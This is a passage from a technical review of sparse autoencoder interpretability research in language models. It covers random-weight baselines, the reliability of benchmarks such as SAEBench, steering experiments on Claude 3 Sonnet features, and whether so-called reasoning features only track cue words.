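| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline result uses the best baseline for each score, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline performs about as well as the trained SAE on every score. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

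The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. If r is a feature's starting direction, training can turn it into

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The feature can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's direction, against about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. The study calculates that the constraint makes it almost impossible for any feature to come within 0.8 of a given concept's direction. But partial alignment can be enough. The feature for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, and it carried that information for the model. So the good scores of soft-frozen SAEs show that the tests don't require accurate directions, but they don't show that random directions do as well as learned ones.

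The other two baselines are stricter, and their probing scores are harder to dismiss. The number of features to choose from partly explains these scores. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match for a chosen direction has a similarity of about 0.09, over four times the typical value. The probing test uses labelled examples to pick the best feature, so a large enough set of random features will contain a useful one.

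An edit in this test should, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. A trained mask selects which features to copy from the token "Tokyo". The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 12, the frozen decoder scored 0.554, barely above that level, while the trained SAE scored 0.720. At layer 19, and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so those near-ties are little evidence about the value of training.

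Across all the models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of the 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of the 30 for editing. Training improves SAEs, but often by too little for a good score to validate the features. The study presents its results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs.

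### Transformers with random weights

Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained token embeddings.

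A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to predict whether the feature fired on marked tokens in other passages. In the larger models, features from random transformers scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, drawing a new one every time a token occurred. Scores fell to near chance, which suggests that the random transformers' good scores depend on consistent token embeddings. A transformer with random weights still gets the same input vector each time "trainers" appears, and that is enough for an SAE to find a feature for the word.

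One such feature, from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, fires on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. Its automatic description begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", which makes the feature seem more abstract than it is. The untrained model has no concept of coaching, but the word alone is enough to predict when the feature fires.

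A short calculation shows how sparse structure in text can survive random weights. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z records which of many rare items are present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The result is a sum of the same rare items in new directions, so an SAE may still be able to separate them. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps in transformers. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with such a step could preserve the sparse structure and perhaps add to it. They did not determine which of these two effects matters more in random transformers.

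If this explanation is right, random models should do worse when useful concepts don't line up with rare items. In language, rare items such as words already line up with meanings, but a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

A different measure did separate the Pythia models. If p_t is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, its token entropy is

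H = −Σ p_t ln p_t.

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that features are abstract. But only trained models had features that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

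According to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers considered the result valid but thought the labelling procedure explained part of it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes a similar point about label-based scores in general, which mix the quality of the label with the interpretability of the feature. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can fail to show a difference even if SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

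### Feature lists built by hand

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a feature list for a task that researchers already understood, to see how well such a list could do. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to three facts about the sentence: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first.

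For each possible value of each fact, Makelov and colleagues computed a direction from labelled sentences. The direction for Anna as recipient, for example, is

u_Anna = (average activation when Anna is the recipient) − (average activation overall).

They then rebuilt each activation as the overall average plus three directions, one for each fact. They used these supervised features as a standard for SAEs in three tests.

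To test approximation, the researchers replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much of the model's usual preference for the right name remained. They also tested removing the reconstruction, keeping only the average activation and the reconstruction error. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

To test control, the researchers changed the recipient from Anna to Mary by subtracting the supervised feature u_Anna and adding u_Mary. An edit succeeded if the model made the same prediction as it did with activations from a real sentence about Mary. For SAEs, they allowed changes to only two features. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of facts could pass by overwriting the whole activation. SAEs with the older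 sum-of-strengths penalty did much worse than the supervised features, but top-k SAEs were competitive with them. Training clearly mattered on this task, since an SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse than a trained one.

Many SAE features matched a simple description, such as a particular recipient, with an F1 score above 0.8. But on the control test, the SAEs came closest to the supervised features when the researchers chose which features to edit by how close the edits brought the activation to its target. Choosing features by their descriptions worked less well, so a list of features can contain useful directions even if the descriptions aren't a reliable way to find them.

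These results show that SAEs can approach the supervised standard in favourable conditions. The successful top-k SAEs were trained on the task's own sentences and used three active features, matching the number of facts. Most published feature lists come from SAEs trained on general text, and such SAEs did worse here. Makelov and colleagues also needed to know the relevant facts in advance, as they would with a probe.

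### How reliable the benchmarks are

Both kinds of comparison depend on the tests being sound. Many SAE studies use SAEBench, the test suite from Karvonen and colleagues. In May 2026, Chanin examined six of its general tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be for the difference to be reliable.

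| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability from labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated its random baselines on the five-dataset probing test, and its main gap was 0.029, below the threshold for single runs. The study averaged over three training runs, so that threshold doesn't apply exactly, but its own significance test also found no significant difference between the two SAEs. A tie on a test this noisy is weak evidence that they are equally good. Repeating the comparison on all 113 datasets would be more informative.

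A test with low noise can still be invalid, so Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. SAEs whose directions were more similar to the true ones generally got higher probing scores. But for single features within the SAEs' range, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy on the probing test with 16 features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is therefore better for identifying a poor SAE than for distinguishing between fairly good ones.

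That range and the 7% to 9% recovery rate measure different things. For the range, Chanin paired each of an SAE's 4,096 features with a different true feature and averaged the similarity of the pairs. The recovery rate is the share of all true features, including thousands of rare ones, that had a close match. An SAE can therefore have reasonable directions for common features and still miss most of the true features.

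Chanin recommends against using two of the tests because they performed badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on two concepts that always occur together, then checks whether ablating the features for one makes the probe rely on the other. At the test's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than an artificial SAE with exactly the right features. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether ablating the features for one class, such as a profession, damages only the probe for that class. Its scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with the similarity of directions (−0.03). When the tests ablated 500 features, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer.

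Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design, training each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several others, the best-scoring variant was different for each seed. A small improvement reported from one training run may therefore be due to chance.

The interpretability and editing tests gave fairly consistent results between runs, but Chanin could not check them against known features because the artificial data contains no language. It is still uncertain whether these tests measure feature quality, even though most of the case for readable feature lists depends on interpretability scores.

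### What a fair control must hold fixed

The right control depends on the claim. To test whether a language model learned a concept during training, researchers should randomise the model's weights but keep the text, tokeniser, SAE training and labelling procedure the same. The scale of the random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that random models resembled trained ones more closely when their weights had the same average and spread as the trained weights than when they had the weights the model had before training.

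To test whether an SAE's learned features matter, researchers should compare it with a randomised SAE of the same width and sparsity, keeping the language model unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) made this comparison with 131,072 features on a task of matching related symbols, including ones from formal mathematics libraries. The random encoder did worse, although it averaged nearly as many active features per token (122.6, against 127.8 for the SAE). This is evidence that the learned features matter. However, the random encoder had 50 or fewer active features on half of the tokens, and 11% of its features never fired, so uneven sparsity may explain some of the gap.

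A third kind of control alters the activations themselves. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studied a particle-physics model whose activations have 128 numbers. It shuffled each number separately across tokens, which preserves each number's range of values but destroys the relationships between them. Standard SAE scores did not separate the trained model from this control or from a model with random weights. The study therefore tested individual features for causal effects, agreement with known physical quantities and replication across seeds.

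### What remains of the claim about representation

A feature's clear label and high average score don't show that the model learned the concept. They support only the weaker claim that the concept can be decoded from the model's activations. Random baselines are consistent with this claim, since it also holds for a transformer with random weights, whose activations merely preserve information about the input word.

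The case is stronger for a feature that fires on many different words with a common meaning. Token identity alone does not easily explain the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages. For a feature labelled "deception", a researcher could check whether it fires on deceptive passages that share no words typical of deception, and whether an SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights has a feature that does equally well. If the feature passes both checks, it probably reflects something the model learned, though the claims about units and use would still need separate tests.

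## A code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet: from when it fires to what it does

Finding out when a feature fires and what it does takes different experiments. Templeton and colleagues ran both kinds on a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to errors in code. The feature comes from the smallest of their three SAEs, which has about a million features.

### Errors in code, but not in English

The researchers began with a short Python function for adding two numbers, "left" and "right", in which "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". One feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It could have been a feature for Python, for typos or for typos in code, so they tried inputs that would distinguish these possibilities.

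The feature also fired on the same bug in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It wasn't a general typo detector either, because it didn't fire on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions. It also fired on a division by zero and on a call to repeat a word −1 times, neither of which contains a typo. The text samples that activated it most included array overflows, strings added to integers and false assertions such as 1 == 2. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, but probably not all of them, because they suspect many other features represent particular kinds of error.

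Testing a feature this way is more careful than naming it from a list of examples, because each new input could have ruled out a label. But each test changes the input and records whether the feature fires. As Templeton and colleagues acknowledge, the tests show only that the feature responds to bugs.

### What steering did

To test whether the feature affects behaviour, the researchers steered the model by setting the feature to a fixed value at every token, leaving the reconstruction error in place. They expressed this value as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation over the SAE's training data, so the normal range is 0 to 1.

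| Program | Feature set to | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | An error message about incompatible types |
| With "rihgt" | Not changed | An error message saying that "rihgt" is not defined |
| With "rihgt" | −5 | 3, the result of adding 1 and 2 correctly |
| With "rihgt", then a prompt for new code | −5 | The function again, without the bug |

The last result depended on the exact wording of the prompt, but each of these results would be hard to explain if the direction had nothing to do with bugs. The error message included an invented file name and line numbers, so steering did more than make a word such as "error" more likely.

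The same SAE had a feature for addition. It fired on the name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as a function that adds, but not when "bar" was a function that multiplies. It also fired when "bar" called another function that adds. The researchers set this feature to 5 and asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

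The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, from the largest SAE. With this feature set to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues consider such results compelling evidence that their interpretations of the features match how the model uses them.

### Values outside the normal range

All of these experiments set the feature to a value it never has on ordinary text. The encoder can't produce a negative number, so −5 is impossible as well as extreme. Applying the value at every token also makes the feature nonzero at tokens where it would normally be zero. So the results are weak evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength.

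The problem remains even if the model responds in proportion to the feature. Suppose the feature is at 1 on a buggy program, and the error message scores 4 points more than the bug-free output. If each unit of the feature adds 1 point to that lead, setting it to −5 takes away 6 points, and the model gives the bug-free output. Ablating the feature takes away only 1 point, and the model still reports the error. So the feature could contribute only a little on real bugs and still produce the steering result. If the response isn't proportional, the contribution could also be zero.

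A commenter in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* overlooked this distinction and cited the −5 experiment as an ablation, which would have set the feature to 0.

Templeton and colleagues say they usually had to set a feature outside its normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas on ordinary text several related features would be active together. A single feature might then need an exaggerated value to make up for the absence of the others. At around 100 times the feature's maximum in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

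Their explanation is plausible, and raising the related features together to the values they have on a real bug could test it. If that also produced an error message, the extreme value used for the single feature would seem to be a harmless substitute. But the explanation also implies that the single feature is responsible for only part of the model's behaviour on ordinary text. The researchers list a mismatch between what a feature does and when it fires as one way they could be misled, though they had seen no evidence of it. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months later, described these experiments as qualitative and treated the usefulness of steering as a hypothesis.

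Of the three features, the addition feature has the best support. It was among the ten features with the strongest attributions when the model worked out the result of a program containing an addition function. Attribution uses the feature's actual activation on the prompt, so this is evidence about how the model normally operates. However, attribution only estimates the effect of ablating the feature.

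### Naming a feature after its strongest activations

A second objection, from *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, is that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is about the bridge in under 10% of the cases where it fires, an estimate made by eye from a published graph. The notes compare the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 to 3, and in a typical case it rated the text irrelevant to the bridge.

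A monitor that shut down a model whenever its code-error feature fired would raise many false alarms, because the feature also fires weakly on text without errors. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some errors. Steering at 10 avoids this problem because it tests only strong activation, well beyond the feature's normal range.

Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this. They report that features become less specific as they fire more weakly, and suggest several possible reasons. The strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE might also separate concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. But they expect very weak activations to mean little, and they argue that the strongest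 ones affect behaviour most.

Commenters on the notes made a similar point and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose 10% of a feature's activations concern the bridge and have a strength of 10, while the other 90% concern other things and have a strength of 1. The bridge then accounts for 10% of the activations but about 53% of the feature's total activity, or 10/(10 + 9).

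Later ablation results partly support both sides. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues compared ablating features that fire on a single vocabulary item with ablating randomly chosen features of similar strength at the same positions. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that ablating the single-token feature always did more damage, the weakest quarter of activations scored 0.27 to 0.43 and the strongest quarter 0.69 to 0.83. Strong activations mattered more, but the weak ones weren't just noise. An ablation study of the code-error feature should report effects separately for weak and strong activations, because averaging them would mix two functions if the weak ones serve some other purpose.

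### Which features matter for "sad"

Templeton and colleagues compared different features with one another, rather than strong and weak activations of the same feature. They used the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which the model should complete with "sad", and measured the score for "sad" minus the score for "happy". They ranked the features active on the prompt by average activity, by attribution and by the effect of ablating them. Each ablation set a feature to zero at a particular token, so its activation stayed within the normal range.

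Attribution and ablation ranked the same two features highest. One fires when someone expresses a need to be alone, and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other fires on sadness, crying and grief, and was active on "John feels", before the model had produced an emotion word. This suggests that by the middle layer the model had partly inferred how John feels, while later layers were still using what he said.

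Ranking by activity gave a less useful list. Several of the most active features responded to the token that marks the start of the text. Among the rest, the feature for the need to be alone again came first, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Someone reading down this list would learn mostly which words the prompt contains and could easily miss the sadness feature.

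The researchers ablated every active feature on this prompt and on one other. Across the two prompts, ablation effect had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activity. Squaring these correlations shows that attribution accounts for about 66% of the variation in ablation effects and activity for 1.4%. Attribution is activity multiplied by the gradient along the feature's direction, so its advantage must come from the gradient.

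The other prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", with the score for "Sacramento" measured against "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the strongest attributions.

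As a control, the researchers used a related prompt that asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. Those two features therefore mattered when the question was about the state, not whenever the text was about Bryant.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked. With a different comparison word, the top features could be broadly related to trivia or geography, and these might only steer the model towards naming some city. On other prompts, the top features mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no intermediate step. The two correlations come from only two prompts, so 0.12 is not a general estimate of how well activity predicts effect.

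The SAE may never have learned some important features, and no ranking can find those. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary SAE training is biased against features that are small in the activations but strongly influence the output. A month before the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had proposed a change to the training loss for a similar reason. A feature is a "representation" in relation to the input and an "action" in relation to the output, so the proposal penalises the SAE for having many features with non-zero attributions as well as many active ones. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones.

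### What a convincing test needs

The same collection of notes includes an experiment that stays close to normal activation values. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers on the Claude study, trained an SAE on a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he took text on which it fired and either set the feature's activation to zero or doubled it. He then compared the rise in the model's loss with the rise from other changes of the same size. He notes that random directions are a weak comparison because an SAE's features probably lie in the parts of activation space that matter most anyway, so he also used stricter ones. Anthropic reports that the features still influenced the model significantly more than expected by chance. The result is preliminary and concerns features on average, so it doesn't show that any particular feature does what its label suggests.

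Setting features to normal values can also fail to correct a model's errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a medical hazard, to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. The model missed 79 of the hazards, although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982). The researchers found 3,695 SAE features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the average values they had in the hazard cases the model caught. This corrected none of the 79 errors. Doubling the values or using random features instead also corrected none.

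This is weak evidence against SAE features in general. The SAE was trained on only 62,662 tokens, all from the same 400 cases, and an average token activated 1,455 of its 16,384 features, which is hardly sparse. The steering also left all 65 correct answers correct, so it may have barely affected the model. But the experiment does show that a statistical association between a feature and a concept means little.

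Control features help separate the effect of a particular feature from the effect of disturbing the model at all. A good control fires about as often and as strongly as the feature under test. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* matched its controls on both and drew 20 random sets of them for each comparison. It found that ablating the selected features did more damage than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design.

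Controls are important when judging whether a feature detects code errors. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, had Gemma 2 2B attempt short Python problems and looked for features that differed between its correct and incorrect solutions. One feature detected incorrect solutions with an F1 score of 0.821, which they call reliable, but flagging every solution would have scored 0.824 because 70.1% of them were incorrect. The feature's AUROC was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

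They then steered with a different feature, which fired more often before correct solutions. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, or about 3 fixed and 4 broken per 100 problems. A third feature, meant to make correct code fail, needed a strength of 287, at which the model filled its code with the digit 8. A control feature unrelated to correctness also had a substantial effect at that strength, so the broken code isn't good evidence about what the third feature does.

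Removing a direction gave a clearer result. Tahimic and Cheng edited the model's weights so that no layer could write the direction of the feature they had used to fix code. This broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% for the control. The control was a single feature from layer 1, while the tested feature was from layer 16, so a closer match would have made the comparison stronger. The direction evidently matters, but the label "correctness" is doubtful. After the edit, the model tended to write comments or nothing, and the feature mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, so it may have more to do with writing code than with getting it right.

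Making predictions before steering features guards against fitting an explanation to the results afterwards. *From Correlation to Cause* set out in advance what it would count as a necessary feature, a contributing one and a mere correlate. It also predicted that the most selective of its name features would not necessarily have the largest effects. Across the fifteen features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, so the more selective features tended to have smaller effects, though the sample is small. When the researcher reworded the prompts, the features' effects weakened substantially, even where their firing patterns held up.

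A label should at least let someone predict which feature will have an effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested this with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs whose features can feed into several later layers. Two features that respond to the word "green" and related text had similar top examples, and both were active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing. The second feature connects to later features for colour codes, which suggested that inhibiting it would affect answers about those codes. Inhibiting it did change the model's answer about the hex code for green, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

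The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the members of each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the top examples, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.457, barely better than chance. The score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the tokens that each feature promotes and the later features that each one connects to. The groups were chosen to be hard, so the scores don't describe typical features. But they support the possibility, raised by Templeton and colleagues in 2024, that a feature's effects can differ from what its firing suggests. The inhibition also used negative values, so it has the same weakness as setting the code-error feature to −5.

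Some side effects of steering are predictable too. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how much it disturbed other features. He then predicted both from measurements that need no steering, such as how closely other features' directions crowd around a feature's own. On new features and new text, the features he predicted would have fewer side effects did better on both measures in GPT-2 Small, but on only one in each of the other models. These forecasts can help researchers choose which features to steer with, but they don't predict what a feature will do.

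A stronger test of the code-error feature would use pairs of programs that differ only in a bug. Researchers would first write down which error messages should become less likely without the feature. They would then ablate it on the buggy versions and, for comparison, ablate control features that fire equally strongly at the same tokens. They would also set the feature on the correct versions to the values it had on the bugs. Other features probably represent particular kinds of error, so researchers would need to ablate those together with this one before concluding from a null result that the model doesn't use information about the bug.

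## Reasoning features that track wording

Researchers could test the code-error feature by adding a bug to a program and changing nothing else, but reasoning is harder to isolate. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These passages differ from ordinary text in vocabulary and style as well as reasoning, so a feature that fires mostly on them might track any of the three.

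### Selecting features by contrast

The common way to find a "reasoning feature" is contrastive selection. Researchers run a model on reasoning texts and on ordinary ones, record how strongly each feature fires on each text, and keep the features that differ most. One measure of the difference is Cohen's d:

d = (average on reasoning texts − average on ordinary texts) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of values within each set.

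A feature that only detects a word can score very high on this measure. Suppose "wait" appears in 98% of the reasoning texts and 1% of the ordinary ones, and a feature's strength is 1 on texts with the word and 0 on the rest. The averages are 0.98 and 0.01 and s is about 0.12, so d is about 8. The feature's AUROC is 0.985, close to perfect separation. But if someone rewords the reasoning texts to avoid "wait" and adds the word to every ordinary text, the AUROC drops to 0, even though the same texts still contain reasoning.

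*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences that a feature tracking the word "wait" would misclassify as to whether they express backtracking. It would miss the backtracking in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and wrongly detect it in "Please wait by the entrance."

### Claims based on steering

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in a version of Llama 8B trained to produce long chains of thought. They chose ten words that suggest hesitation or second thoughts, like "wait" and "maybe", and scored each SAE feature by how much of its activity fell within a few tokens of them. Features that fired around many of the words scored higher than those that fired around only one. They then read examples for the 200 top-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty,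 exploration or reflection.

They then steered with these features at twice each feature's maximum activation. With the most effective feature, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best gain was 4 points. The gains of up to 2.2 points on a third benchmark, MATH-500, are less informative because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose which features to test further. They also report that steering lengthened the chains of thought by up to 20.5%, but the feature with the largest AIME gain made them slightly shorter.

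He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a stronger effect in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They compared a prompt asking for a direct answer with one asking for step-by-step reasoning, then kept the features that improved answers when steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised one feature, and only while the model produced the first token of its answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy with the direct prompt rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% reached with the step-by-step prompt. The average answer grew from 17 to 83 tokens.

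### Inserting a few words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features chosen by contrast respond to reasoning or to its wording. Their main experiments used three layers each of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, with SAEs of 16,384 features. They also used one layer of the reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues had studied, with the same 65,536-feature SAE. The reasoning texts came from two collections, one of chains of thought for hard maths problems and one covering general questions. The ordinary texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. In total, the main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection.

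For each combination, the researchers took 1,000 texts of each kind, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They kept the 100 features with the largest d as candidates, and the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. A pure word detector would fall in that range if its word appeared in 40% of the reasoning texts and 4% of the ordinary ones.

They then listed the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. Some versions had three tokens at the front or scattered through the text, and others had short phrases inserted. They classified each feature by the largest increase in its activation that any of eight versions produced.

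| Effect of inserting words | d | Share of all candidates | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2 | 26% | 10–55% |

Between 45% and 90% of candidates therefore failed this test, depending on the combination, but those figures include candidates with weak effects. If activations follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 means a text with the inserted words outscores an ordinary one only about 56% of the time, against 50% for chance. The large effects are more convincing. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, inserting words typical of the maths collection produced an average d of 1.40, compared with 0.91 between real reasoning and ordinary text.

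Gemma 2 2B and 9B were less sensitive. In these models, 43% to 56% of candidate features showed at least a small effect, and only 1% to 8% showed a large one. So the share of features that a few words can activate depends heavily on the model and its SAE.

A large effect shows that the words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but the feature might also respond to reasoning. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting words raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the close match in averages depends on a minority of very high values.

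### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidates barely responded to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these from each combination, 248 in all. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and examples, and had it propose what the feature detects. Gemini then tried to write two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that still activates the feature, to at least half its maximum on the reasoning examples;
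- a paraphrase of a reasoning example that keeps the meaning but brings the feature below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. None of the 248 qualified, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of another 117 features from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models qualified either.

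One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired both on a passage that multiplied 63 by 400 in two stages and on instructions for packing china, with the plates wrapped "separately" and the cups "individually". Gemini's interpretation was that the feature detects language about handling things one at a time. Another feature fired on explanations of AI methods and on advice for tourists, as long as they followed the pattern "To do this, you first need to… Then…".

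These examples are good evidence that the features depend on wording. The score of 0 out of 248 is harder to interpret, because the line between reasoning and other text is debatable. Working out how to pack china safely is arguably reasoning too. Some of the paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One states that healthcare benefits from machine learning and lists some applications, so even a genuine reasoning feature might not fire on it. Running the same procedure on a direction known to track some kind of reasoning would show whether any feature could pass.

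The results also don't directly refute the two earlier studies. Ma and colleagues selected new candidate features by Cohen's d and did not specifically test the 46 features from Galichin and colleagues or the one He and colleagues used for steering.

### Why sparse coding may keep the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why SAEs would learn cue words. They write an activation on reasoning text as

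h = a v + b g

where v is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. They treat g as random, spread evenly over m directions perpendicular to v and to one another, with an average squared length of 1. They also assume that the SAE already has a feature for v and for each of the m directions. As in the toy example with French and questions, a sparsity penalty of λ then lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets to zero any that are smaller than that.

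Let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that the cutoff is 0.2. The code keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8. If g covers 4 directions, its typical strength in each is 1/√4 = 0.5, and the code keeps about half of g's squared length on average. If g covers 400 directions, its typical strength in each is only 0.05, and almost nothing reaches the cutoff. In general, the share that the code keeps is at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / 2b.

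With 400 directions, u is 4 and the share is below 0.01%. The cue and the rest of the reasoning contribute equally to the activation, but only the cue appears in the features. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for top-k SAEs. Absorption requires one concept to imply another, whereas this effect needs only a concept spread thinly across many directions.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that g is spread evenly. If each piece of reasoning used 4 of the 400 directions, at a strength of 0.5 each, the code would keep all four at 0.3. The researchers use this mathematical model to motivate their experiments, and it doesn't establish how thinly real reasoning is spread. If it is spread thinly, reasoning may be another concept that the language model represents but the feature list lacks, like some of the London boroughs.

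### Steering and suppression again

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three features with the largest d at layer 22, again at twice their maximum activation.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

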